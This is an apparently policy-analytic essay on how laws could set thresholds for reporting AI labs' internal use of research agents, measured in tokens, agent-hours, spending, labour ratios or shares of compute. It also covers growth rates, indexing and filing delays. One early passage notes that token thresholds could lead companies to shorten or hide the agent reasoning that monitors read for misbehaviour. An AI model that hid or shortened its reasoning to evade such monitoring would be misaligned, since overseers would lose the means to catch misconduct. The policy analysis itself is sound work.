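For one agent doing one job, the largest token count is 150 times the smallest. If a statute specified only "tokens processed", a company could choose the smallest count. Counting the tokens models write is the clearest option, but it gives little weight to agents that read a lot and write little, such as those that monitor training runs or search logs.

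Companies could also lower the count by switching to a model that divides text into fewer tokens. If each token held 20% more text, the same text would need about 17% fewer tokens. Tokens also don't represent a fixed amount of work. A small model that sorts error messages may produce as many tokens as a frontier model that designs experiments, but use a fraction of the computing power.

Agents write out much of their reasoning, and monitors read it to look for misbehaviour. A threshold on written tokens would give a company a small extra reason to shorten this reasoning or keep it out of text altogether. This incentive probably wouldn't outweigh the ordinary pressure to save money, but regulators should avoid rewarding either change.

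Token counts can at least be checked against a company's use of its chips. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for every parameter it uses. An inspector who knew the model's size and how long it ran on the company's chips could estimate how many tokens it had produced. The estimate wouldn't expose a small error, but a company that reported only a tenth of its tokens would have to explain how it had used the remaining chip time.

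### Spending at list prices

A company can use prices to add up different kinds of tokens. It multiplies the tokens from each model by the price it charges outside developers, so a frontier model's output usually counts for more than a small model's, and cached text counts for less if the price list discounts it. The total is what an outside developer would pay for the same usage, which differs from what the company spends on running the models.

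OpenAI's August figures, more than $600 a day for the median researcher and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile, are in this form and set a minimum for the total. In an organisation of 1,000 researchers, the top 100 would use at least $7,000 each and the next 400 at least $600 each:

100 × $7,000 + 400 × $600 = $940,000 a day

That is $940 per researcher, with about three-quarters of the spending coming from the top tenth of researchers. Over 21 working days, total spending comes to nearly $20 million. Reporting the median would make a company's average use look much smaller than it was, so a law based on spending should require companies to report the total.

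The same figures allow a rough conversion between agent-hours and dollars. OpenAI's ratio of agent to human time implies 24.8 agent-hours per researcher a day, so $940 a day comes to at least $38 per agent-hour. At that rate, one million agent-hours would cost at least $38 million.

The biggest gap in this measure is unreleased models, which have no list price but are a main reason for governments to ask about internal use. A statute could require the company to value them at the price of its most expensive public model, which would be easy to check but somewhat arbitrary. If the company could pick the "closest" public model instead, it could choose a cheap one. It could also cut its public prices to avoid reporting, but it would lose revenue from customers.

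### The Navier–Stokes run under five triggers

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much the measured scale of AI use can depend on the unit. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to settle whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and the agents generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much text full-time.

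If all the agents ran throughout, they used 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours. This is a maximum, since some may have started late or stopped early. Dividing the tokens by the hours gives about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or 41 per second. If only half of the agents were running on average, the agent-hours would halve and the tokens per agent-hour would double.

The next table compares this run with a hypothetical lab that keeps 1,500 sessions open day and night all year. The lab's agents are active a fifth of the time and, while active, write tokens at the same rate as OpenAI's. The thresholds are also hypothetical, and the spending figures assume $10 per million tokens written.

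| Illustrative trigger | Navier–Stokes run | Steady lab |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 instances at any moment | 10,000: reports | 1,500: does not report |
| One million agent-hours in a month | At most 880,000: does not report | 1.08 million: reports |
| 100 billion tokens written in a month | 130 billion: reports | 32 billion: does not report |
| $1 million at list prices in a month | $1.3 million: reports | $320,000: does not report |
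| Average of 1,000 instances over a year | About 100: does not report | 1,500: reports |

Triggers based on peak instances or token count catch an intense project that finished in under four days but miss routine use, while triggers based on total agent-hours or average instances over the year do the opposite. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the project's 880,000 agent-hours average out to only about 100 instances running at once.

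The spending row is the least reliable because it counts only the cost of the agents' output. If the project had cost as much per agent-hour as OpenAI researchers' everyday use of agents, it would have cost about $33 million.

OpenAI runs many other agents, so a real filing would include their hours as well as the project's. Just 167 more instances running continuously for a 30-day month would bring the company's total to one million agent-hours.

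The run would also have stayed under 100 billion tokens a month if it had begun 48 hours before the end of a month, because about 71 billion tokens would have fallen in the first month and 59 billion in the next. A law could close that gap by counting tokens over any 30 consecutive days. A company could just as easily avoid the peak trigger by running fewer agents for longer. With 4,900 agents instead of 10,000, the same agent-hours would take about seven and a half days, and the company would stay under 5,000 instances.

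A rolling 30-day total seems the most sensible of these periods for a reporting law. It doesn't depend on a single afternoon of heavy use by one employee, and a company can't lower it by queueing a project's work over a few extra days. An important project can take less than a week, so a yearly average would reach the regulator too late to be of much use.

### Why a fixed amount means less each year

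Whatever unit a legislature picks, more companies will reach the threshold over time because they will be able to run more agents. But companies will also be able to do more research while staying below it, because each agent-hour or token will achieve more.

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If growth continued at that pace and each lab's use grew in line with capacity, a lab with about 300 agents running day and night would pass one million agent-hours a month within a year, and a lab with 66 would pass it within two. Use inside a frontier company can rise faster. At Anthropic, agent-hours first exceeded human hours in March 2026 and were six times human hours by August.

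A spending threshold also weakens as prices fall, because a company could expand its use of agents considerably and still remain below it. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $1 million a month would buy as much performance next year as $13 million buys now.

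Better models cause a similar problem for hours and tokens. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The index doesn't measure output per hour, but OpenAI has more direct evidence from its own researchers' tasks, where agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. An hour of agent time in July therefore probably produced more finished work than one in January, though both count the same toward a threshold. Faster chips add to this effect by letting an agent take more steps per hour.

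Training-compute thresholds have already become outdated in much the same way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed number of operations stops corresponding to a fixed level of capability. The link between capability and compute in the first stage of training has also weakened, according to the study, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning when someone uses them. The study recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of trying to track a particular level of capability. This requires changing the threshold as the field advances, which the EU's AI Act allows, and the study proposes regular reviews with help from expert groups. Usage thresholds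 would probably need more frequent changes, because a company trains a large model only occasionally but can add thousands of agents in a day.

### Indexing and review

A legislature could write the adjustment into the law, as some governments do when they raise tax bands with inflation. Each year the regulator would multiply the threshold by an index. The choice of index greatly affects the threshold within three years, as this extrapolation of Epoch AI's estimates shows.

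| Years after the law starts | Agent-hours a month, raised with agent capacity (4.6-fold) | Agent-hours a month, raised with compute (2.6-fold) | Monthly spending that buys the same performance (13-fold cheaper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 | 4.6 million | 2.6 million | $77,000 |
| 2 | 21.2 million | 6.8 million | $5,900 |
| 3 | 97.3 million | 17.6 million | $460 |

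The agent-hour columns go up and the spending column goes down because they hold different things constant. If the law is meant to cover only the heaviest users, its threshold should rise with the industry. If it is meant to require a report whenever a company can do a certain amount of research with agents, the threshold should fall as agents improve. Lawmakers have to decide which of these they want before they choose a formula for indexing the threshold.

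An index also needs a publisher that companies trust. On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI, a private research group, published a new way of measuring inference capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw computing speed. The new method may well be better, but a revision like this could move a legal threshold without a vote or a public consultation. A government statistics office could publish the index instead, but it would need usage data that companies don't yet have to provide.

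Periodic review leaves the threshold to a regulator's judgement. It handles surprises better, such as a model that suddenly makes agents much more productive, but companies are less certain what next year's rule will be. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that expert advice in this field dates quickly, and say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

The regulator should review the threshold often enough to keep up with growth in agent capacity. At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity more than doubles in six months and grows about 21-fold in two years. With annual reviews, like those California plans for its definitions of frontier models and developers, capacity would be 4.6 times its starting level by the end of each cycle. More frequent reviews cost more and give companies less time to adapt their logging. One compromise is an automatic yearly increase that the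 regulator can cancel or reduce, with a full review every second year.

There is also a case for never raising the threshold. A lab that uses one million agent-hours a month doesn't become less capable because its rivals now use fifty million, and if its agents have improved, it can do more than before. Filing a usage figure would cost the additional companies little compared with running that many agents. Most of the extra work would fall to the regulator, which would have to read filings from a growing number of companies whose use of agents had become ordinary.

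## Which sizes and structures of lab each threshold catches

A small lab whose use of agents is growing reaches a proportional threshold before an absolute one, while a large lab reaches the absolute threshold first. The lab size at which this order switches depends only on the two thresholds set in the statute, so a legislature can calculate it before passing the law.

### The crossover size

Let *H* be the hours that a lab's researchers work in a month, *R* the agent-hours per human hour that trigger a proportional threshold, and *T* the monthly agent-hours that trigger an absolute one. The lab reaches the proportional threshold when its agents run for *R* × *H* hours, and the absolute threshold when they run for *T* hours. The two coincide when:

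*R* × *H* = *T*, or *H* = *T* / *R*

With the illustrative values of three to one and one million agent-hours, *H* is 333,333 human hours a month. If each researcher works 160 hours a month, the crossover size is about 2,083 researchers.

A lab with 1,000 researchers reaches the proportional threshold of three to one at 480,000 agent-hours, less than half the absolute threshold of one million. A lab with 4,000 researchers would need 1.92 million agent-hours to reach the proportional threshold, so it would pass the absolute one long before that.

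| Lab | Human hours a month | Agent-hours a month | Three to one | One million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers, ratio of 10 | 3,200 | 32,000 | Reports | Does not report |
| 300 researchers, ratio of 2 | 48,000 | 96,000 | Does not report | Does not report |
| 3,000 researchers, ratio of 5.7 | 480,000 | 2.74 million | Reports | Reports |
| 5,000 researchers, ratio of 2 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | Does not report | Reports |

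The lab with 5,000 researchers runs fifty times as many agent-hours as the lab with 20. Only the smaller lab has to report under the proportional rule, and only the larger one has to report under the absolute rule.

An absolute threshold is equivalent to a ratio of agent-hours to human hours that falls as the lab gets bigger. One million agent-hours is 312.5 per human hour at the 20-person lab, where each researcher would need about 69 agents running day and night to reach it. At a lab with 5,000 researchers, it is 1.25 per human hour. A lab with 10,000 researchers would have to report once each of them had an agent running for five hours of an eight-hour day, which many people would call ordinary use of a tool.

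The crossover size changes in direct proportion to the absolute threshold.

| Absolute threshold, agent-hours a month | Crossover size | Labs in the previous table that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 208 researchers | Those with 3,000 and 5,000 |
| 1 million | 2,083 researchers | Those with 3,000 and 5,000 |
| 10 million | 20,833 researchers | None |

At the lowest setting, the lab with 300 researchers falls only 4,000 agent-hours short of the threshold. At the highest, the lab with 5,000 researchers reaches neither threshold, though its agents run for 1.6 million hours a month. An absolute threshold of ten million agent-hours a month can catch a lab that a three-to-one rule misses only if the lab has more than about 20,833 researchers. Anthropic's entire staff is about a quarter of that number, so the absolute threshold would probably add few labs.

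A legislature can lower the crossover to 208 researchers by changing either threshold, but the two changes have opposite effects on coverage. Cutting the absolute threshold to 100,000 agent-hours lets the absolute rule catch more labs, while raising the proportional threshold to 30 to one leaves the proportional rule catching none of the four labs.

The result depends on whose hours count. Chan and colleagues would leave out business, marketing and legal staff, as well as staff who build products on top of existing AI systems. OpenAI's definition includes some people who support the research. A lab with 1,500 core researchers and 1,000 support staff is below the crossover if only the researchers count, and above it if the support staff count too.

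### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's research organisation had passed the three-to-one threshold by mid-August 2026. It may also have passed the absolute threshold of one million agent-hours, but that depends on its headcount, which OpenAI's September report doesn't give. At the August ratio of 3.1, it would have needed about 2,016 people to reach one million agent-hours. At the November ratio of 5.7, it would have needed about 1,100. If the organisation has 1,500 people, it passed the absolute threshold after mid-August and by November.

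Anthropic had about 5,300 employees across all roles on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's registration filing. This is about 50% more than the "more than 3,500" in Fortune's article, so the estimate of 3.4 million interactive agent-hours in August was probably too low. With 5,300 employees and six agent-hours for each hour an employee works, the total is about 5.1 million, and Anthropic passes both thresholds.

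If the law counted only active time, it might exclude four-fifths of those hours. The ratio would then fall to 1.2, well under three to one. The total would be about 1.02 million hours with 5,300 employees but 0.67 million with 3,500, and Anthropic was growing quickly enough that its August headcount may have been somewhere in between. Outsiders can therefore get a clear result from the proportional rule here without knowing the headcount, but applying the absolute rule requires a headcount they can't determine precisely.

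These figures cover the whole company, and Anthropic's researchers may well use agents more than its sales staff do. Anthropic's total headcount was only about 940 at the end of 2024 and has since grown past the illustrative crossover size.

### The same agents in different companies

Whether a company meets an absolute or a proportional threshold can depend on its structure as well as its size. Suppose four companies each run 1.2 million agent-hours a month for AI research, using 30 units of compute, and no one else at these companies uses agents. They differ only in how many people they employ and what else they use compute for.

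| Company | Staff | Total compute | Agent-hours per staff hour | Agents' share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with no product | 1,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 30% |
| Lab that also serves customers | 3,000 | 300 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Lab inside a large technology company | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.075 | 1% |
| Lab with few staff and much compute | 100 | 1,000 | 75 | 3% |

All four labs would report under an absolute threshold of one million agent-hours. The lab with no product and the lab with few staff would report under a three-to-one rule that counted all staff. Only the lab with no product would report under a threshold of 20% of all compute.

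#### Labs with and without products

Suppose two labs do identical research, each using 100 units of compute for R&D, including 30 for AI agents. If the first lab has no other compute and the second uses another 200 units to serve customers, the agents' share of total compute is 30% at the first lab and 10% at the second. Their share of R&D compute is 30% at both.

The distortion may be smaller in practice than in this example. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D, and that less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the same six months, so a company can have a very popular product and still use most of its compute for research.

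If customers used a third of a company's compute and research used the rest, agents that used 30% of the research compute would use 20% of the total. The company would then have to report under a 25% threshold based on research compute, but not under one based on total compute. The gap between the two percentages could widen quickly if the company slowed its research or won many new customers.

If a threshold is set as a share of R&D compute, the company has to decide which compute counts as R&D. This can be unclear, because a model that serves customers may also generate examples for training its successor. Companies already divide these costs in their accounts, so an auditor could at least check whether a company's usage filing divides them the same way.

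#### A research lab inside a large technology company

In a large company, employees outside the research lab use agents too. Suppose the lab has 1,000 people and runs five agent-hours for every hour they work, which makes 800,000 agent-hours a month. If the company's other 99,000 employees run one agent-hour for every five hours they work, they add about 3.2 million.

If the law applies to the research lab alone, the lab reports under the proportional threshold but not the absolute one. If it applies to the whole company, the company reports under the absolute threshold, because its total of nearly four million agent-hours is well above it, but not under the proportional one, because the ratio is only about 0.25. Four-fifths of the company-wide total would come from outside AI research.

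The research organisation is the better boundary, but the statute has to define it. Toner and colleagues count designing improved hardware as AI R&D when it contributes to better AI, so a technology company's chip designers would fall within the boundary. Chan and colleagues' rule would exclude product engineers who add a chatbot to a spreadsheet. An engineer who fine-tunes a model for the company's search engine could plausibly be counted either way.

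Companies could restructure to avoid either threshold, but in different ways. A company with two million agent-hours could divide its research among three subsidiaries of about 667,000 each, and none would reach an absolute threshold of one million. This wouldn't get all of them under a proportional threshold. The company's overall ratio is an average of the subsidiaries' ratios, weighted by their human hours, so at least one subsidiary must be at or above the overall ratio. To lower its ratio, the company would have to add people, for example by moving a thousand product engineers who rarely use agents into the research division.

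A usage trigger could easily address splitting by adding up affiliates' agent-hours, just as state laws already add up affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer is large. Stopping a company from padding its research division is harder, because companies reorganise for many legitimate reasons.

An average over the research organisation can also hide a small team that has automated most of its work. If 30 people in a lab of 3,000 researchers use 50 agent-hours for every hour they work, and everyone else uses one, the lab's ratio is about 1.5 and its total is about 715,000 agent-hours, so it reports under neither threshold. If those 30 people founded their own company and worked the same way, it would pass a three-to-one threshold immediately. Chan and colleagues propose breaking down headcount by team, and breaking down agent-hours the same way would reveal such a team.

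#### A lab with few staff and much compute

The 100-employee company in the table has 75 agent-hours for every human hour, far more than heavy use of today's coding tools would produce. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users of the coding agent Codex at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 agent-hours a day each. Over an eight-hour workday, 60 agent-hours is 7.5 for every human hour. A hundred people using agents at that rate would produce about 126,000 agent-hours in 21 working days, an eighth of the absolute threshold.

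A group of 100 people would need agents that started and managed other agents, mostly without waiting for a person, to reach 1.2 million agent-hours a month. At OpenAI's list prices, this would cost at least $46 million a month, based on the earlier estimate of at least $38 per agent-hour. A lab that ran its own model on its own chips might pay much less, though few groups of that size have enough chips.

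A threshold based on the share of compute works poorly for this lab. Most of its compute goes to training, so its agents use just 3%, although they do nearly all the work that people do elsewhere. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments that people mainly designed with the compute used for experiments that AI mainly designed. This comparison would show if agents designed most of the lab's training experiments.

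#### An open-weight developer

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer's total computing therefore doesn't include the computing those users do themselves.

A threshold of 20% of all compute can require an open-weight developer to report but not a competitor with identical research and an equally popular model. If the competitor serves its own customers, its agents might use 30 of 300 units of compute, or 10%. The open-weight developer publishes its weights and lets others host the model, so its agents would use 30 of 100 units, or 30%. This difference is unrelated to automation. Measuring against R&D compute removes it, as it does for labs without products. Many open-weight developers also sell access to their own hosted version, and their shares would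 fall in between.

The labour ratio can make an open-weight developer look more automated than it is if it leaves out volunteers who improve the developer's training software, since their hours are on nobody's payroll. An absolute threshold avoids this problem. If it measures spending at list prices, though, the statute would have to specify which price counts, because several hosts may charge different prices for the same open model.

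Neither kind of threshold covers what others do with a model's openly released weights. If a hundred small labs run the model as a research agent, their use isn't the developer's internal use, and each lab's own total may be tiny. The developer may also fall outside the stricter state duties, which depend on annual revenue of $500 million, because a company that gives its main product away may not earn that much.

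### How much compute frontier research needs

The case for covering small labs depends heavily on whether a few people with many AI agents can do frontier research without an enormous computing budget.

A small lab can afford to run a great many agents long before it can afford to train a frontier model. At OpenAI's prices, the 20-person lab could buy its 32,000 agent-hours for something like $1.2 million a month. If more than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill went to R&D, its research compute alone cost about $750 million a month or more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes far larger future spending, and Downing's article reports $800 billion for chip contracts. The two figures presumably cover different commitments.

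A leading lab spends more than the minimum that the work requires. Anthropic, for example, pursues many projects at once and trains models for sale. But there is reason to think that agents can't simply replace compute. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Wu, who argue that compute and cognitive labour are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that more of one does little good without more of the other. If a lab's chips can run ten experiments a week and its agents propose 200, the agents may help it choose a better ten, which could be worth a lot, but the lab still can't test the other 190.

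OpenAI's own evidence fits this picture without proving it. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, rising as use of coding agents grew. OpenAI's available compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents. The company says compute is a limit on progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Toner and colleagues describe several ways automation could play out, which have very different consequences for small labs. In one, AI systems do a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Labs overcome the bottlenecks, and research becomes tens or hundreds of times as productive. A small lab that reached that point first could matter enormously. In another, automation spreads just as widely, but a given amount of compute yields too little progress to keep the cycle going.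 In that scenario, a 20-person lab would be highly automated but not very important.

Reaching a dangerous level of capability may take much less compute than leading the field, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one, according to the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 article *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In distillation, for example, they train the small model on the large model's outputs, which can give it much of the large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

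A lab that distills a large model depends on someone else having trained it, so distillation is better evidence that small labs can catch up than that they can pull ahead. That distinction matters less if the government is concerned about models that help design weapons, because a lab with such a model is dangerous even if other labs had one first.

### Whether small labs should have to report

The obvious objection to covering small labs is cost. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nowhere near a catastrophic risk. Its article is about which models the law should treat as frontier models, and therefore subject to audits and risk frameworks. Reporting a monthly usage figure would cost far less, but the cost of logging doesn't fall in proportion to a lab's size. One full-time employee who maintains the logs and prepares the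 filings is 5% of the staff at a 20-person lab and 0.02% at a 5,000-person lab.

The number of filings could be a bigger problem than the cost of each. Two founders who each work 160 hours a month reach a three-to-one ratio at 960 agent-hours, which is two agents running 16 hours a day for 30 days. Without a coverage test, a proportional threshold would catch a very large number of start-ups, most of which pose no special danger, and the regulator would have to find the few important filings.

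The coverage tests in state law now exclude almost all such firms but will exclude fewer as training runs grow. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models will presumably come from companies much smaller than today's leaders.

Supporters of covering small labs can argue that agents make a team more productive than its size suggests. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree.

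Even if Kwa is right, doubling the output of 20 people gives the output of 40. A tenfold gain would match a lab of 200, which is still small by the standards of Anthropic or OpenAI. Gains of this size don't justify treating every small lab as a potential leader, particularly since Anthropic's researchers had far more compute. The case for doing so becomes much stronger if agents can replace the researchers' judgement as well as their coding, because the lab's output would then no longer depend on how many people it had.

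Oversight is a better reason to look at small labs. The higher the ratio of agent activity to human work, the more each employee would have to check. The 20-person lab has ten hours of agent activity for each hour of human work, compared with two at the lab with 5,000 researchers. A small lab is also less likely to have a security team, an internal auditor or anyone else whose job is to question the research.

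Chan and colleagues describe a related danger. If automation leaves very few human researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them could decide whether to build and release dangerous capabilities. An absolute threshold would catch such a lab only if the lab ran a huge number of agents.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered distilled models, which would have brought in some developers that never did a very large training run of their own. It also set a floor of $100 million in compute costs. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. The think tank would instead base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation keep it up to date. The law could then cover a small lab with a dangerous model and exempt a larger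 one whose models were harmless, but testing every candidate takes more work than checking a revenue figure.

On balance, most small labs should be exempt. They have too little compute to advance the frontier, and a regulator swamped with their filings would be more likely to miss the exceptional small lab that can. But the exemption should depend on a lab's compute or the capabilities of its models, because headcount is a poor substitute for either. Chan and colleagues note that automation may reduce headcount, though they also expect human labour to become more valuable as long as some tasks still need people. If the law exempted labs with fewer than 200 researchers, a lab that replaced 900 of its 1,000 researchers with agents could stop reporting just as it became far more automated.

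## How each threshold treats fast-growing labs

As a lab grows, its internal use of AI can rise above an absolute threshold while falling below a proportional one. Suppose a lab's internal agents use 10 of its 50 units of compute, and a year later they use 40 of 250. The agents' use has quadrupled, but their share has fallen from 20% to 16% because total compute grew fivefold. A threshold of 18% of compute would require the lab to report only in the first year, while a threshold of 30 units would require it to report only in the second.

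Hiring can also lower a labour ratio, even while a lab's use of agents grows. A lab with 200 researchers and 112,000 agent-hours a month has 3.5 agent-hours for every human hour. If it grows to 1,000 researchers and quadruples its agent-hours to 448,000, the ratio falls to 2.8, below the illustrative threshold of three to one.

The opposite happens when agent use grows but staff numbers stay level. If the 200 researchers go from 48,000 agent-hours a month to 192,000, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 6, and the lab has to report under the proportional rule while it is still far below one million agent-hours. Cutting staff also raises the ratio. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a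 lab cut its staff by 40% and kept its agent-hours the same, a ratio of 3 would rise to 5.

So far, agent use has grown faster than staff. Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but its agent-hours rose from roughly equal to human hours in March to six times as many in August. A falling share of compute is a more realistic problem, because a lab can double its compute by opening one data centre but can't double its research staff nearly as easily.

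### Time to reach a threshold

If a lab's monthly agent-hours start at *A₀* and grow by a factor of *g* each year, they reach *A₀* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. Setting this equal to the threshold *A\** and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(*A\**/*A₀*) / ln *g*

A lab that uses 50,000 agent-hours a month would have to increase its use twentyfold to reach one million. If its use grows tenfold each year, this takes ln 20 / ln 10 = 1.30 years, or about 15.6 months.

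How soon a lab reaches a proportional threshold also depends on hiring. If agent-hours grow by a factor of *g* a year and human hours by a factor of *h*, the ratio grows by *g*/*h*, so a lab with a ratio of *r₀* reaches a threshold of *R* after ln(*R*/*r₀*) / ln(*g*/*h*) years. Suppose the lab with 50,000 agent-hours has 200 researchers, which makes its ratio 1.56, and its agent-hours grow tenfold a year. It then reaches the threshold after ln(*R*/1.56) / ln(10/*h*) years.

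| Yearly growth in staff | Months to three to one | Months to one million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| Twofold | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| Fivefold | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Tenfold | Never | 15.6 |

In the last row, the lab has 4,000 researchers by the time it reaches one million agent-hours, and its ratio is still 1.56. If a legislature used only the proportional threshold, the lab would never have to report.

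### Plausible growth rates

The published figures give very different values for *g*, even at one company.

OpenAI's agent time per researcher rose by 84% between mid-August and November, which is about 11-fold a year if the two figures are three months apart. If the later figure is an October average, the gap is nearer two months and the yearly rate is about 39-fold. The Rundown AI also reports that this runtime had increased elevenfold, but doesn't give a start date. An elevenfold rise over ten months would be about 18-fold a year, and over six months it would be 121-fold. A law that requires growth figures should therefore specify the dates between which growth is measured.

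Spending has grown faster than hours. The median researcher's daily use, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, doubling roughly every month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, from Epoch AI, finds the same rate using breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at particular dates. A median can move differently from a total, so the two series aren't strictly comparable. Researchers may also have moved to more expensive models, in which case part of the growth in spending did not come from running more agents.

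| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Months from 50,000 to one million | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 51.9 | A hypothetical slow lab |
| 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | 23.6 | The world's capacity to run agents |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 15.6 | Close to OpenAI's agent time per researcher, August to November 2026 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.2 months | 5.2 | Median use in OpenAI's research department, November 2025 to June 2026 |
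| 4,096-fold | 1 month | 4.3 | OpenAI researchers' use at list prices |

The 1,000-fold annual rate is extrapolated from OpenAI's June report, in which median use in the research department, measured in output tokens, grew 56-fold in seven months. No lab could sustain that rate for long. If agents use 1% of a lab's compute, their use can grow at most a hundredfold before the lab needs more chips or more efficient models. For planning, growth of between 4.6-fold and 40-fold a year seems reasonable, but a reporting rule also has to work when use doubles every month for a few months.

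Growth also comes in jumps. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, OpenAI's chart shows median daily spending rising from about $50 in April to $150 in June, staying flat into July, then reaching about $600 by late August. Someone measuring growth between June and July would have concluded that it had stopped.

Because the formula uses logarithms, raising the threshold delays the date a fast-growing lab reaches it by less than legislators might expect. Doubling the threshold to two million agent-hours adds one doubling time, or 3.6 months at tenfold annual growth. The definition of an agent-hour can matter more. If the law excluded idle time and the lab's count fell to a fifth, the lab would reach the threshold 8.4 months later.

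Counting hours may also understate how quickly agents' finished work is growing. In October, agents at OpenAI completed without help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the increase.

### How late the report arrives

Regulators always see old figures, and the faster a lab grows, the more those figures understate its current use. Suppose a law requires a quarterly filing and allows 45 days after the quarter ends to submit it. If a lab passes one million agent-hours a month on the first day of a quarter, the filing can arrive four and a half months later. By then, the lab would be running about 2.4 million agent-hours a month if its use grows tenfold a year, or 22.6 million if its use doubles every month.

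Averaging adds to the delay, because an average over a period of growth is lower than the rate at the end. For steady growth, the average over the last *T* years is the current rate multiplied by:

(1 − *g*^(−*T*)) / (*T* × ln *g*)

If a lab's internal AI use grows steadily at tenfold a year, its average use over a quarter is 0.76 times its use at the end of that quarter. Over a full year, the ratio is 0.39. By the filing deadline, internal use at the lab in the example would be about 1.75 times the quarterly average it reports.

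The next table applies several tests to a lab that grows tenfold a year, starting when its monthly rate passes one million agent-hours. It leaves out the time allowed for filing. A 45-day deadline would multiply the figures in the last column by another 1.33.

| Test for one million agent-hours a month | Months until the lab meets it | Monthly rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate on any day | 0 | 1.0 million |
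| Rolling 30-day total | 0.5 | 1.1 million |
| Rolling three-month average | 1.4 | 1.3 million |
| Average for a calendar quarter | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.3 to 2.3 million |
| Rolling twelve-month average | 4.9 | 2.6 million |
| Average for the previous calendar year | 4.9 to 16.9 | 2.6 to 25.6 million |

The last row has a wide range because a small difference in when a lab crosses the threshold can delay coverage by a year. The law covers the lab from January 2028 if its average for 2027 is barely above one million, but not until January 2029 if the average is barely below, by which time the lab uses over 25 times the threshold.

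An annual test on the previous year's figures has the advantage that a company knows on 1 January whether the law applies to it. That is probably why the state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue in their coverage tests. But measuring once a year is less reasonable for internal use of agents than for revenue, at least while that use can grow several-fold in a year.

A peak test has no delay, but a short burst of use can trigger it. The rolling 30-day total has a delay of only about two weeks, so it is still the best choice for a fast-growing lab. A rolling three-month average would give the regulator a smoother figure but add about another month of delay.

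How often a company files is a separate choice from how it averages. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have companies report every quarter on the automation of their AI R&D. These reports would be modeled on the ones that listed American companies file each quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A quarterly filing could contain three monthly totals instead of one average, so the regulator could see whether use was accelerating. This would add almost no work, since the company needs the monthly totals to calculate the average.

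#### Delays in the coverage test

A usage trigger applies only to labs that the law already covers. ARI would cover a developer that has trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer meets the compute test when it starts such a run, but meeting the spending test takes longer. A new lab that spends $20 million a month on training meets it after five months. If the law counted spending in the previous calendar year instead, a lab that began spending in March wouldn't be covered until January.

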